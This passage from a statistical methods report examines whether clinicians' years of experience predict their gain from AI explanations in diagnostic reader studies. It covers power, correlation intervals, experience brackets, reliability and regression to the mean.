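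Those two had little to gain. They scored 84% and 85% unaided, and the AI's own balanced accuracy was 83.5% on the larger set of lesions from which the researchers drew these cases. The third senior scored 73% unaided, close to the mid-career readers, and gained about as much as they did. This is what we would expect if better readers have less room to improve, and the whole group fits the same pattern. When unaided accuracy is held constant, the correlation between years of experience and gain shrinks from −0.63 to about −0.09. Nine readers are too few to settle the matter, especially since a lucky unaided score makes the later gain look smaller. But there is no sign in these data that years mattered for any reason other than skill.

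The gains in the table also combine the effect of the predictions with that of the explanations. In an additional test, Yan and colleagues showed readers only the probability of cancer, and they report that readers did better when they also had the explanations. They don't report in the main text whether this extra benefit was larger for juniors. The study therefore suggests that less skilled radiologists gain more from a good AI, but it doesn't show who gains more from its explanations.

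### Eight sleep scorers with long experience

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, had eight professional sleep scorers mark arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings of brain activity, breathing and other signals. The AI suggested where arousals began. The version with explanations also showed the AI's confidence, the threshold it used and the signals that had most influenced each suggestion. Scorers had the AI's help either from the start or as a check after they had scored the recording themselves.

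When scorers used the AI as a check, they performed about 30% better with explanations than without. But each condition used a different patient's recording, so the improvement could reflect differences between patients instead of the explanations. The researchers also judged performance against the clinical annotations they had used to train the AI, which favours scorers who accept its suggestions. Measured against a consensus of the human scorers, the average F1 score was 0.57 both without the AI and with it as a check. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed events and false alarms.

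The study can't compare novices with experts, because all eight scorers had worked in sleep diagnostics for at least four years, and more than half for over ten. None of its four primary and nine secondary objectives concerns experience. Still, years of experience may be a poor measure of skill, since the scorers' unaided results ranged from 0.39 to 0.70 when measured against the consensus. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about what counts as an arousal, as the scorers agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance.

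Of the four studies so far, only the one by Nicolson and colleagues related experience to the gain from explanations.

| Study | Readers | How researchers recorded experience | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 | Four brackets of years in fetal ultrasound | Experience and gain from explanations: no significant relation |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | 28 | Years in the profession, grouped into brackets | Experience and overall accuracy: no significant relation |
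| Yan and colleagues | 9 | Exact years | Average gain of three juniors and three seniors from predictions and explanations combined |
| Kraft and colleagues | 8 | Brackets of years in sleep diagnostics and in arousal scoring | Conditions with and without explanations, for the whole group |

### Neurosurgeons who rarely changed their minds

In *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues had 35 neurosurgeons grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans. The explanations were heat maps made with SmoothGrad, which reduces noise by averaging the heat maps for many slightly altered copies of a scan. In an earlier version of the paper, Jin and Fatehi say they chose SmoothGrad from 16 methods based on computational tests of how accurately each one explained the AI.

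According to Ud Din and colleagues, the neurosurgeons were right on 82.5% of scans unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with explanations. The increase from 87.7% to 88.5% was not significant. With predictions alone, the neurosurgeons nearly matched the AI's accuracy of 88.0%, so they could improve much further only by spotting its mistakes. Of the decisions that readers changed because of an explanation, 31% were wrong.

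By a rough estimate, the explanations changed few decisions. The 35 neurosurgeons made 875 decisions at each stage, so a gain of 0.8 percentage points is about seven more correct decisions. If 69% of the changes corrected an error and 31% introduced one, about 18 changes would produce that gain, or one for every two neurosurgeons. Ud Din and colleagues report only group averages, but even if they had recorded each neurosurgeon's experience perfectly, there would be little benefit to predict because so few answers changed.

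In *Never tell me the odds* (2024), Cabitza, Natali and colleagues showed 16 readers similar past cases instead of highlighting parts of the image. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, and specialists benefited most, according to the review by Ud Din and colleagues. Yan and colleagues also used similar cases, but juniors gained more in their study. The results may differ partly because those juniors' gains include the benefit of the predictions themselves. Chance could also explain the difference, because both comparisons split a small group of readers into smaller ones.

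## How many readers a correlation needs and what experience brackets lose

The ten readers in the fetal ultrasound study made 650 estimates at each stage, but the sample size for testing whether experience predicts gain is ten, because each reader has one level of experience and one overall gain. More images would make each reader's gain less noisy, but the study would still have one reader in its lowest experience bracket and four in its highest.

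Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call the error of counting observations as if they were people "inflating the units of analysis". With ten participants, a correlation has to reach 0.63 to be significant. If researchers enter two measurements from each participant as 20 rows, the threshold drops to 0.44. With 650 rows it would drop to 0.08, and almost any pattern among the ten sonographers would count as significant. The breast ultrasound analysis that seems to have entered 28 clinicians as 112 rows had the same problem. A mixed-effects model can validly use all the rows because it accounts for which reader produced each one, but the data still contain only ten values of experience.

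### The interval around a correlation

A correlation can't go above 1 or below −1, so the uncertainty around a strong correlation is lopsided. A true correlation of 0.9 can easily come out as 0.7 in a small sample but can't come out as 1.1. The statistician Ronald Fisher solved this by converting the correlation to a scale without limits:

$$z = \operatorname{atanh}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

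On this scale, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) is about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for *n* readers, whatever the correlation. The 95% interval is therefore

$$z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

and applying the inverse function, tanh, to both ends turns it back into correlations.

In the 2024 melanoma study, *r* is 0.20 and *n* is 116, which gives *z* = 0.203 on Fisher's scale. The margin is 1.96/√113 = 0.184, so the interval on that scale runs from 0.018 to 0.387. Converted back to *r*, the interval is 0.02 to 0.37, which matches the one Chanda and colleagues reported.

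Fisher's standard error is for Pearson correlations, but both melanoma studies used Spearman correlations. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, recommend multiplying Fisher's standard error by √(1 + r²/2) in that case. In their simulations, the adjusted intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time with as few as 20 observations. At a correlation of 0.20, the adjustment widens the interval by 1%, which doesn't change the rounded figures.

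Bonett and Wright calculated that a study needs 382 readers to estimate a Spearman correlation of about 0.1 with an interval 0.2 wide. The interval is 0.35 wide in the 2024 study and about 0.50 wide in the 2025 study. If ten readers showed a correlation of exactly zero, the interval would run from about −0.63 to 0.63.

### The chance of finding a real relation

Three studies tested whether clinicians' experience correlates with their gain from explanations. For each study's sample size, the table shows the smallest correlation that would be significant and the study's power for three true correlations. Power is the probability of a significant result when the true correlation has a given size.

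| Readers | Smallest significant correlation | Power if truth is 0.1 | Power if truth is 0.2 | Power if truth is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 6% | 8% | 13% |
| 61 | 0.25 | 12% | 34% | 65% |
| 116 | 0.18 | 19% | 58% | 91% |

Nicolson and colleagues found no significant relation between experience and gain, but a study with ten readers would miss a true correlation of 0.3 in 87% of cases. Their result was therefore likely whether or not a relation existed.

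Researchers usually aim for 80% power. To get it, the true correlation on Fisher's scale has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero, to reach significance, plus another 0.84 as a margin for bad luck. Solving for the number of readers gives

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{atanh}(\rho)}\right)^2$$

where *ρ* is the true correlation. MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes required*, from a brain research unit in Cambridge, also gives a rule of thumb for Pearson correlations: 8 divided by the square of the correlation.

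| True correlation | Readers for 80% power | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 | 800 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 89 |

Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of readers needed to detect it. The 2024 study had enough readers to detect a correlation of 0.3 but was well short of the 194 needed for 0.2, the correlation it reported.

The researchers hadn't planned either melanoma study around this question. For the first, they set a minimum of 30 readers. For the second, Chanda and colleagues considered anything above 25 sufficient, citing general guidelines on when averages start to follow a bell curve. Those guidelines cover whether a statistical test will behave properly, not whether a study has enough readers to detect a correlation. With 25 readers, a study would detect a true correlation of 0.2 about 16% of the time.

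### Why significant results from small studies are too large

With ten readers, a correlation must be at least 0.63 to be significant. Any significant result is therefore at least twice the true correlation if the truth is 0.3, and at least three times if it is 0.2. A small study that finds a significant correlation has almost certainly overestimated it, unless the true correlation is very strong.

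Bertoldo, Zandonella Callegher and Altoè (2022), in *Designing Studies and Evaluating Research Results*, reexamined a famous brain-imaging study with 13 participants. It had reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at being left out of a game and activity in one brain region, but other researchers had suggested 0.25 as a realistic value for correlations of this kind. If the true correlation is 0.25, a study with 13 participants has 13% power. Significant correlations from such studies are on average 2.58 times as large as the true one, and about 3% of them have the wrong sign. With 125 participants, the average exaggeration falls to 11%.

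The same thing happens when researchers compare the averages of two groups. In *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026) simulated clinical trials with different amounts of power. The significant differences averaged 2.86 times the true difference at 10% power and 1.13 times at 80% power.

Statisticians disagree about how useful these ratios are. Jaksic and colleagues point out that the usual version, which Bertoldo and colleagues use, ignores the sign of each result and so exceeds 1 even when nobody discards the non-significant ones. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that such ratios help neither to design studies nor to interpret them. The ratios also depend on a guess about the true effect, unlike the threshold of 0.63. That threshold is enough to show that a study of ten readers can't produce an estimate of a modest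 correlation that is both significant and accurate.

False positives from small samples tend to be large, so a large correlation in a few people isn't good evidence of a real relationship, though people often assume it is. Makin and Orban de Xivry simulated pairs of unrelated variables and looked only at the correlations that were significant by chance. These were mostly between 0.5 and 0.75 with 15 participants, and between 0.2 and 0.25 with 100.

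The one strong correlation in the fetal ultrasound study, −0.74, was between how helpful readers found the explanations and the change in their error. Its confidence interval runs from about −0.93 to −0.21, so the true relation could be nearly perfect or fairly weak. This range is approximate because Fisher's method, which was used to calculate it, is less reliable in very small samples. Bonett and Wright cite advice from 1938 to use the method only with 25 or more observations.

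### Testing many characteristics

Nicolson and colleagues found that correlation while checking many possible predictors. A characteristic with no real relation to gain still has a 5% chance of testing as significant. Across *k* independent tests of such characteristics, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 40% for ten tests and 64% for twenty. The chance is lower when the characteristics are correlated, as age and experience are.

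After a Bonferroni correction, the P-value of 0.014 would stay below 0.05 with three tests (0.042) but not with four (0.056). With ten tests, a correlation among ten readers would have to reach about 0.80 to be significant. Two similar questions about the explanations also gave significant results, which is mildly reassuring, but the same ten people answered all three questions, so the results are close to a single finding.

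Multiple testing weakens the evidence that helpfulness is a predictor, but it doesn't add evidence that experience is not one. Correcting for it makes every test stricter, which further lowers the chance of detecting a real relation with experience.

### The two melanoma correlations together

The correlations with experience in the two melanoma studies have to be compared directly to establish that they differ. Makin and Orban de Xivry include in their list of ten common statistical mistakes the practice of inferring a difference because one study found a relation and the other didn't.

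On Fisher's scale, 0.20 becomes 0.203 and −0.08 becomes −0.080, a difference of 0.283. The standard error of the difference combines the two studies':

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{113} + \frac{1}{58}} = 0.162$$

The difference is therefore 1.75 standard errors, which gives a P-value of about 0.08. That is weak evidence that the studies disagree, but it doesn't establish that they agree, because two studies of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true correlations were about as far apart as 0.20 and −0.24.

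The intervals are 0.02 to 0.37 for the first study and about −0.33 to 0.18 for the second, so any true correlation between 0.02 and 0.18 fits both. If there is a single true correlation, the best estimate is an average that weights each study by its number of readers minus three:

$$\frac{113 \times 0.203 + 58 \times (-0.080)}{171} = 0.107$$

Converted back, the average is a correlation of about 0.11, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.25. At 0.11, the more experienced of two randomly chosen dermatologists would gain more 54% of the time, compared with 57% at a correlation of 0.20. The research group published both correlations even though only one was significant, so the average is less likely to be exaggerated than the significant result alone.

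The average depends on some assumptions more than others. Fisher's method treats the two groups of readers as separate people, but 39 names appear in both studies' lists of participants. This overlap hardly matters. If all 39 were in both analyses, their two measures of experience correlated at 0.5 and their gains in the two studies correlated at 0.3, the P-value for the difference would fall from 0.08 to 0.07, and the interval around the average would become −0.05 to 0.26.

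The studies' different measures of experience matter more. If dermoscopy use and years as a dermatologist predict gain equally well, 0.11 is a better estimate than either study's own correlation. If only dermoscopy use predicts gain, 0.11 is too low for dermoscopy use and too high for years as a dermatologist. The calculation also can't correct for the 15 readers missing from the 2025 correlation, who seem to have gained far more than the rest.

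### The highest correlation that brackets allow

All three studies related gain to brackets or levels of experience rather than exact amounts, so everyone in a bracket gets the same experience rank. Because gains still differ within a bracket, the Spearman correlation can't reach 1 even if gain rises perfectly with experience. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) warns that this limit can make a correlation misleading unless one also knows its highest possible value.

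If four readers have 1, 3, 12 and 30 years of experience and their gains rise in the same order, the ranks for both experience and gain are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the rank correlation is 1. If the study records only "under 10 years" and "10 years or more", the experience ranks become 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5, and the correlation drops to 0.89.

The general formula follows from how much ranks vary. For *n* readers with no ties, the squared distances of the ranks from their average add up to (n³ − n)/12. When *t* readers share a bracket, they all take its average rank, which removes (t³ − t)/12 from that total. Call the original total *B* and what remains after the ties *A*. If gain follows experience perfectly, the products in the top half of the correlation formula also add up to *A*, because each bracket's rank is the average of the ranks it replaced. The highest possible correlation is then

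$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{A \times B}} = \sqrt{\frac{A}{B}} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\sum (t^3 - t)}{n^3 - n}}$$

where the sum runs over the brackets. The tie-corrected Spearman formula in the appendix to *Bayesian Detection of Abnormal ADS in Mutant Caenorhabditis elegans Embryos* (2018), a paper on worm embryos, reduces to the same expression when only one of the two variables has ties.

The 2024 study had 7, 11, 31, 52 and 15 readers at its five experience levels. The sum of t³ − t over the levels, where t is the number of readers at each level, is 175,332. Dividing that by n³ − n, which is 1,560,780, gives 0.112, so the highest possible correlation is √(1 − 0.112) = 0.94.

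This ceiling is also roughly the factor by which brackets shrink a weaker correlation, provided the trend is the same within brackets as between them. The number of readers needed depends on the square of the correlation, so multiplying the study's number of readers by the square of this factor gives the number that would be as informative with exact experience recorded.

| Experience measure | Readers at each level | Highest correlation | Equivalent readers |
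|---|---|---|---|
| Dermoscopy use, 2024 | 7, 11, 31, 52, 15 | 0.94 | 103 of 116 |
| Years as a dermatologist, 2025 | 12, 14, 13, 22 | 0.96 | 56 of 61 |
| Years in fetal ultrasound | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.95 | 9 of 10 |

Grouping experience into brackets weakens the correlation only slightly. If the five levels in the 2024 study stand for a finer scale of dermoscopy experience, the correlation on that scale would have been about 0.21 instead of 0.20. Ties among the gains in accuracy weaken it a little more. The 30 readers whose accuracy didn't change are tied, but those ties alone would lower the highest possible correlation by only about 1%.

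### Splitting readers in half

Researchers often go further and split readers at the median, calling the upper half "experienced", which weakens the correlation between experience and gain much more. If experience follows a bell curve, a median split multiplies that correlation by √(2/π), or about 0.80. This factor is the correlation between a reader's exact experience and the half they fall in, and it equals readers' average distance from the mean in standard deviations.

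Squaring 0.80 gives 0.64, so the median split reduces the effective sample by about a third, from 116 readers to about 74. A study would need 306 readers after a median split, instead of 194, to detect a true correlation of 0.2 with 80% power. With experience levels like those of the 2024 study, it would need 219. The loss is smaller when researchers would otherwise have used ranks, because ranks already ignore how far apart the readers are. By the formula for ties, two equal groups still allow a correlation of 0.87 and reduce the effective sample by a quarter.

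A split at ten years puts a reader with nine years of experience in the same group as a first-year resident, but in a different group from a reader with eleven. Researchers can also choose the cut-off, so they could test five, eight and ten years and report only the one with the clearest difference.

### Open-ended brackets, gaps and narrow ranges

The formula for ties assumes that the trend is equally strong everywhere. This is least safe in the top bracket, because "over 10 years" covers both a dermatologist who qualified eleven years ago and one about to retire. In the 2025 study, 22 of the 61 readers were in this bracket, which accounts for about 60% of the loss from ties. In the ultrasound study, four of the ten sonographers were in the top bracket.

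The 22 dermatologists in the 2025 study gained 0.4 points on average. They may all have gained about that much, but the average would be the same if the half with 11 to 20 years of experience gained 2.4 points, like their younger colleagues, and the half with more than 20 years lost 1.6. If experience starts to matter only late in a career, an open-ended bracket can hide nearly all of the effect, and the ceiling of 0.96 does not account for this.

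Brackets that overlap or leave gaps add smaller errors. The ultrasound questionnaire offered "6–10" and "≥10" years, so a sonographer with exactly ten years could tick either. It also had no option between five and six years. Such flaws move a reader to the next bracket, which barely affects a correlation. A wide gap is worse if readers who fit no bracket skip the question, because the study then loses them.

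A narrow range of experience does more damage than brackets. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian veterinary research institute, lists among its assumptions that the sample covers the same range as the population of interest. Suppose experience and gain correlate at 0.3 among all clinicians, but a study recruits readers who vary only half as much in experience. The trend explains 9% of the variation in gain among all clinicians. Halving the spread cuts the explained part to a quarter, from 0.09 to 0.0225, while the unexplained part stays at 0.91. The correlation among the recruits is then

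$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0225}{0.0225 + 0.91}} = 0.16$$

and detecting it takes about 320 readers instead of 85. The 2024 study is open to this problem, since 98 of its 116 readers used dermoscopy regularly. A weak correlation among them is compatible with a stronger one in a group that included more general practitioners and trainees. Studies that recruit only trainees and senior specialists have the opposite problem. Leaving out the middle stretches the range, and the correlation comes out higher than it would among clinicians in general.

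### Relations that rise and then fall

Pearson and Spearman correlations measure trends in one direction. If mid-career readers gain most, perhaps because they know enough to check an explanation but still have room to improve, the correlation can be zero even though experience matters a lot. For example, if five equal-sized groups, ordered from least to most experienced, gain an average of 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0 points, the correlation between group and average gain is zero.

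The average gain in each experience bracket can show a curve that a single correlation hides. In the 2025 study, the averages were 2.1, 2.6, 2.3 and 0.4 points, which looks more like a plateau followed by a drop than a steady decline. But individual gains had a standard deviation of almost 10 points, judging by the standardised effect that Chanda and colleagues report, so an average over 13 readers is uncertain by about 6 points in either direction. That is far more than the differences between the brackets.

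### Which limit matters more

In the studies so far, the small number of readers limits the estimates much more than grouping experience into brackets does. If the 2024 study had recorded dermoscopy experience exactly, its estimate would have moved from 0.20 to about 0.21, with an interval just as wide. With twice as many readers and the same five experience levels, an estimate of 0.20 would have had an interval from 0.07 to 0.32. The ultrasound study lost the equivalent of one reader by using brackets, but it needed 184 more readers to detect a correlation of 0.2.

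Measuring the wrong kind of experience can weaken a study as much as having too few readers. If a correlation of 0.2 falls to 0.1 because the study asks about years of experience instead of dermoscopy use, it needs 783 readers instead of 194. Asking for exact years instead of brackets would reduce that number by only a small fraction.

No single reader study is likely to recruit 783 dermatologists, almost seven times as many as took part in the 2024 study. If the true correlation is near the pooled estimate of 0.11, combining studies is the realistic way to detect it. Researchers would need to ask the same questions about experience in each study, preferably with exact answers, and publish each reader's experience and gain.

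## Why a reader's gain is hard to measure

Each reader's gain is a rough estimate, although more readers would make the correlation between experience and gain more precise. In the 2025 melanoma study, readers saw 16 images per stage, so one changed answer moved a reader's balanced accuracy by 6.25 points, more than twice the average gain of 2.8 points from explanations.

### How much luck spreads the gains

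The gains in the 2025 study had a standard deviation of about 9.7 points, which is the average gain of 2.8 divided by the standardised effect of 0.29 that Chanda and colleagues report.

Luck alone could produce that much spread. Suppose a reader has an 80% chance of diagnosing each image correctly. Over 16 images, luck gives the reader's score a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{16}} = 0.10$$

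or 10 points. A gain is the difference between two such scores, so it contains the luck of both. Its standard deviation is 10 × √(2(1 − *ρ*)), where *ρ* is the correlation between the two passes. If the passes were independent, luck would spread the gains by about 14 points. If they correlated at 0.5, it would spread them by 10. Some correlation is likely, because readers saw the same images both times and a mole that misleads a reader once will often do so again.

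The observed standard deviation of 9.7 points in readers' gains is no more than chance would produce in either case. Even if explanations helped everyone equally, the gains would vary this much if readers switched between right and wrong for no systematic reason on only 15% of the images, which is between two and three images each.

If every reader really gained 2.8 points and the other differences were due to chance, about 37 of the 76 readers would improve, 21 would get worse and 18 would stay the same. The actual numbers were close to this, at 34, 20 and 22, so we can't conclude that explanations harmed the 20 readers who got worse. *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?* makes the same point about reaction times. If people did not really differ, their measured effects would still vary by about 28 milliseconds around an average of about 50, even with 100 trials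 per condition.

The 2024 study looks similar. Its average gain of 0.9 points and P-value of 0.34 imply a standard deviation of about 10 points. Chanda and colleagues secretly repeated one image, which could have shown how inconsistent readers were, but the paper's main text doesn't report how often readers changed their answer.

None of this shows that all readers gain the same amount. Suppose real gains had a standard deviation of 4 points and readers also changed their answers on two of the 16 images by chance. Those chance changes would have a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the combined standard deviation would again be 9.7. The real differences would still matter, since about a quarter of dermatologists would truly do worse with explanations. The study's data cannot distinguish this case from one in which everyone gains 2.8 points.

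A significant average gain doesn't show that a study can reliably tell which readers gain more than others. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, explains that large differences between people make an average effect harder to detect but make the people easier to rank. If every reader gained the same amount, the average gain would be easy to detect, but there would be no differences for experience to predict.

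### Reliability and attenuation

The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people. In the example above, real differences contribute 4² = 16 to the variance of the gains and luck contributes 78, so the reliability is 16/94, or 0.17.

Gains are usually less reliable than the scores they come from, because subtracting one score from the other removes most of the stable skill they share but keeps the random error in both. The first study in *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) tested students twice, three weeks apart, on a task in which they reported the direction of an arrow and ignored the arrows around it. Reaction times had a reliability of 0.74 when the surrounding arrows matched and 0.66 when they conflicted. The difference between the two had a reliability of only 0.40, although each student had completed 240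 trials of each kind.

Unreliable measures weaken correlations. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of } x \times \text{reliability of } y}$$

If experience and real gain correlate at 0.3, and their measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.17 respectively, the expected correlation between the measures is 0.3 × √(0.8 × 0.17) = 0.11. The pooled estimate from the two melanoma studies is also 0.11, so the correlation between experience and real gain could be considerably stronger than that estimate.

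Showing each reader more images would help. The table keeps the same assumptions and changes only the number of images per stage.

| Images per stage | Spread from luck (points) | Reliability of gains | Expected correlation | Readers for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.8 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 639 |
| 40 | 5.6 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 320 |
| 80 | 4.0 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 213 |
| 160 | 2.8 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 160 |

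Showing each reader 80 images instead of 16 cuts the number of readers needed by two thirds. It raises the total number of readings from about 10,000 to 17,000 per stage, but dermatologists with time to spare are scarcer than images. Chanda and colleagues kept to 16 because readers in a pilot study tired after more than 20, so a longer test would need several sittings. *Do Individual Effects Reflect Quantitative or Qualitative Differences in Cognition?*, a psychology paper, cites a rule of thumb of at least 100 trials per condition for studying individual differences, and its own simulations suggest 200 when the trials are noisy.

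Researchers can also use Spearman's formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation. If gains in the 2024 study had a reliability of 0.17, the true correlation would be about 0.54, rather than the measured 0.20. The more experienced of two clinicians would then have the larger true gain nearly 70% of the time, compared with 57% for measured gains. A hospital would care about true gains, since luck on a 15-image test doesn't affect future patients. But the correction also widens the confidence interval, from 0.02–0.37 to about 0.05–1.00, and it depends on a reliability that nobody has measured. Hedge and colleagues present their own corrected correlations as illustrations, not as a basis for inference.

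Comparing novices with specialists doesn't avoid the problem. In *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025) show that poor reliability affects differences between groups as well as differences between individuals, contrary to several papers they quote. Suppose novices really gain 4 points more than specialists, and real gains within each group have a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference is then one standard deviation, and a study that measured real gains without error could detect it with about 32 readers. Measured gains have a standard deviation of 9.7 points, so the same difference is 0.41 standard deviations and a study needs about 185 readers to detect it.

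### Ceilings and floors

A reader who gets 15 of 16 images right with predictions alone can gain at most one image from explanations, but could lose several. Because of this ceiling effect, the reader's score can barely rise even if the explanations greatly improve their understanding of the lesions. A floor effect occurs when the images are so hard that some readers guess at both stages, because an explanation that helps them a little may still not lead them to the right answer.

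The choice of images can affect which group seems to benefit. Easy images leave specialists no room to improve, so novices gain more. Very hard ones may leave novices guessing, so specialists gain more. Researchers can reduce the problem by including images of varied difficulty and checking how many readers in each group score close to 100% or to chance.

Researchers sometimes infer a ceiling from very little data. In the lung cancer study *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a radiologist with 26 years of experience improved significantly with AI. A second radiologist, with 15 years of experience and a higher unaided score, did not. The study suggests that the second had reached a ceiling. That may be right, but the first could also have scored unusually low by chance without AI and then returned to their normal level.

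### Regression to the mean

Extreme scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones because they are partly luck, an effect called regression to the mean. It creates a negative correlation between a reader's baseline score and their gain from that baseline, even when nobody's real ability changes. Readers who were lucky at baseline tend to seem to get worse, and those who were unlucky tend to seem to improve.

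Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, derive the size of the effect. If the baseline *x* and the later score *y* have standard deviations *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ and correlate at *ρ*, then

$$\operatorname{corr}(y-x,\,x) = \frac{\rho s_y - s_x}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2 - 2\rho s_x s_y}}$$

When the two scores have the same spread, this simplifies to

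$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Even if all readers truly gain the same amount, their baseline scores and measured gains correlate negatively. The correlation is −0.71 if scores on the two passes are uncorrelated, −0.50 if they correlate at 0.5, and −0.32 if they correlate at 0.8. This is regression to the mean, and it shrinks as readers see more images because each score then depends less on luck. Ceilings on scores also produce a negative correlation, but showing readers more images doesn't remove them.

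Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, using real data from 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. When they calculated unaided error and gain from AI on the same cases, radiologists with larger errors seemed to gain significantly more (P < 0.001). They call this result "hallucinated". The relation was no longer significant when they measured unaided error on one set of cases and gain on another, so that luck on a case could not affect both measurements.

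Splitting readers into high and low scorers has the same flaw. Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022), in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level and the Modulatory Effects*, generated random before-and-after scores for 50 imaginary people. The lower half still improved significantly, and the upper half got significantly worse.

The distortion would be large in the 2025 melanoma study. Its published intervals imply that readers' scores had a standard deviation of about 12.5 points with predictions and 10.5 with explanations, and that the two scores correlated at about 0.66. Suppose every reader's true gain was 2.8 points. If Chanda and colleagues had split the readers at the median score with predictions, the lower half would have appeared to gain about 6 points and the upper half nothing.

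Grouping readers by years in practice is much safer. Those years are fixed before the test begins, so luck on the test doesn't affect which bracket a reader falls in, and it cancels out on average. In a small bracket, it may not cancel out in any one study.

That could explain why, in the 2024 study, the seven readers who rarely use dermoscopy did best with predictions alone and lost most when explanations were added. Although nobody selected them for their scores, their scores are why they stand out. In a group of seven, luck can easily move the average by 4 points. The intervals in the 2024 paper imply that scores at the two stages correlated at about 0.6, so a lead that arose by chance should shrink by around 40% at the next stage.

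Good luck with predictions would produce both the high accuracy and the large drop, so they are not two separate pieces of evidence that explanations harm inexperienced readers. It would also lower inexperienced readers' gains and so raise the correlation between experience and gain, which may account for some of the reported 0.20.

#### Measuring skill without the bias

One better way to test whether skill predicts gain is to measure skill and gain on separate cases, as Yu and colleagues did. In a three-stage study, researchers can instead use the unaided score as the measure of skill, because the gain from explanations is the difference between the two later stages and doesn't include that score. This avoids most of the bias, though some luck may carry over when the same images appear at every stage.

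Lega and colleagues also describe the statistician P. D. Oldham's method of correlating the gain with the average of the two scores instead of with the first score. In the 2025 melanoma study, the intervals imply a correlation of about −0.58 between gain and the prediction score, but only about −0.23 between gain and the average, which is borderline significant. The second correlation reflects the narrower spread of scores with explanations, which could mean that explanations helped weaker readers more or that the best readers had no room left to improve.

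Clifton and Clifton recommend adjusting for the baseline score when comparing groups in a randomised trial. The adjustment is less safe for experience groups, because they may really differ in skill, and adjusting for a noisy baseline score does not fully remove that difference.

### When the explanations always come last

Both melanoma studies showed the explanations last, so each reader's measured gain also includes the effects of anything else that changed between stages, such as practice, memory or patience.

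Chanda and colleagues argue that memory probably played little part. They didn't tell readers that the images were repeats, the average gap in the 2025 web study was three weeks, and earlier research found that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. They acknowledge that this research used radiology images. They also note that readers may have been more diligent in one phase than in the other. If busy senior dermatologists rushed the last stage while trainees didn't, experience would correlate negatively with gain regardless of the explanations' effect.

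In *The virtual reference radiologist*, radiologists read scans unaided and then, about six days later on average, with AI. The correct diagnosis was among their top three for 181 of 240 scans unaided and 188 with AI, and the increases were greatest among those with little experience. Because the AI reading came second, those radiologists may have benefited most from the AI or from seeing the scans again.

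Researchers can separate the effect of explanations from the effect of practice by showing half the readers the explanations first, though these readers may then remember the explanations when they see the predictions alone. Researchers can also give some readers the predictions twice and never show them explanations. Any improvement in that group comes from practice, and researchers can check whether it depends on experience. The spread of gains in that group would also show how inconsistent readers are, which the calculations above are missing.

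In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed an experiment in which 667 people answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a language model. Because the AI phase came second, they added data from people who worked alone both times to estimate the effects of learning and fatigue separately. These order effects didn't explain the benefit of AI, and ignoring them had made the benefit look slightly too small.

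### A model of every reading

Instead of reducing each reader to one gain, researchers can analyse every diagnosis with a mixed-effects model. Let *p* be the probability that reader *i* diagnoses case *j* correctly. The model predicts the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which are 4 to 1 when *p* is 80%:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E + \beta_2 X_i + \beta_3 (E \times X_i) + \beta_4 S + u_i + v_i E + w_j$$

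*E* is 1 when the reader sees an explanation with the prediction and 0 when the reader sees only the prediction. *X* is the reader's experience minus the average. *S* is 0 in the first session and 1 in the second.

| Term | What it represents |
|---|---|
| *β*₀ | Accuracy of a reader with average experience using predictions alone |
| *β*₁*E* | The effect of explanations on that reader |
| *β*₂*X* | How accuracy with predictions alone varies with experience |
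| *β*₃(*E* × *X*) | How the effect of explanations varies with experience |
| *β*₄*S* | Practice or fatigue |
| *u* | How skilled this reader is compared with others of equal experience |
| *vE* | How much more or less this reader gains than others of equal experience |
| *w* | How easy this case is |

The answer to the report's question is *β*₃, which is positive if experienced readers benefit more from explanations and negative if novices do. The effect of practice can be separated from the effect of explanations only if some readers see the explanations first, because otherwise *E* and *S* are identical. Adding *S* × *X* would allow for the possibility that practice helps novices more.

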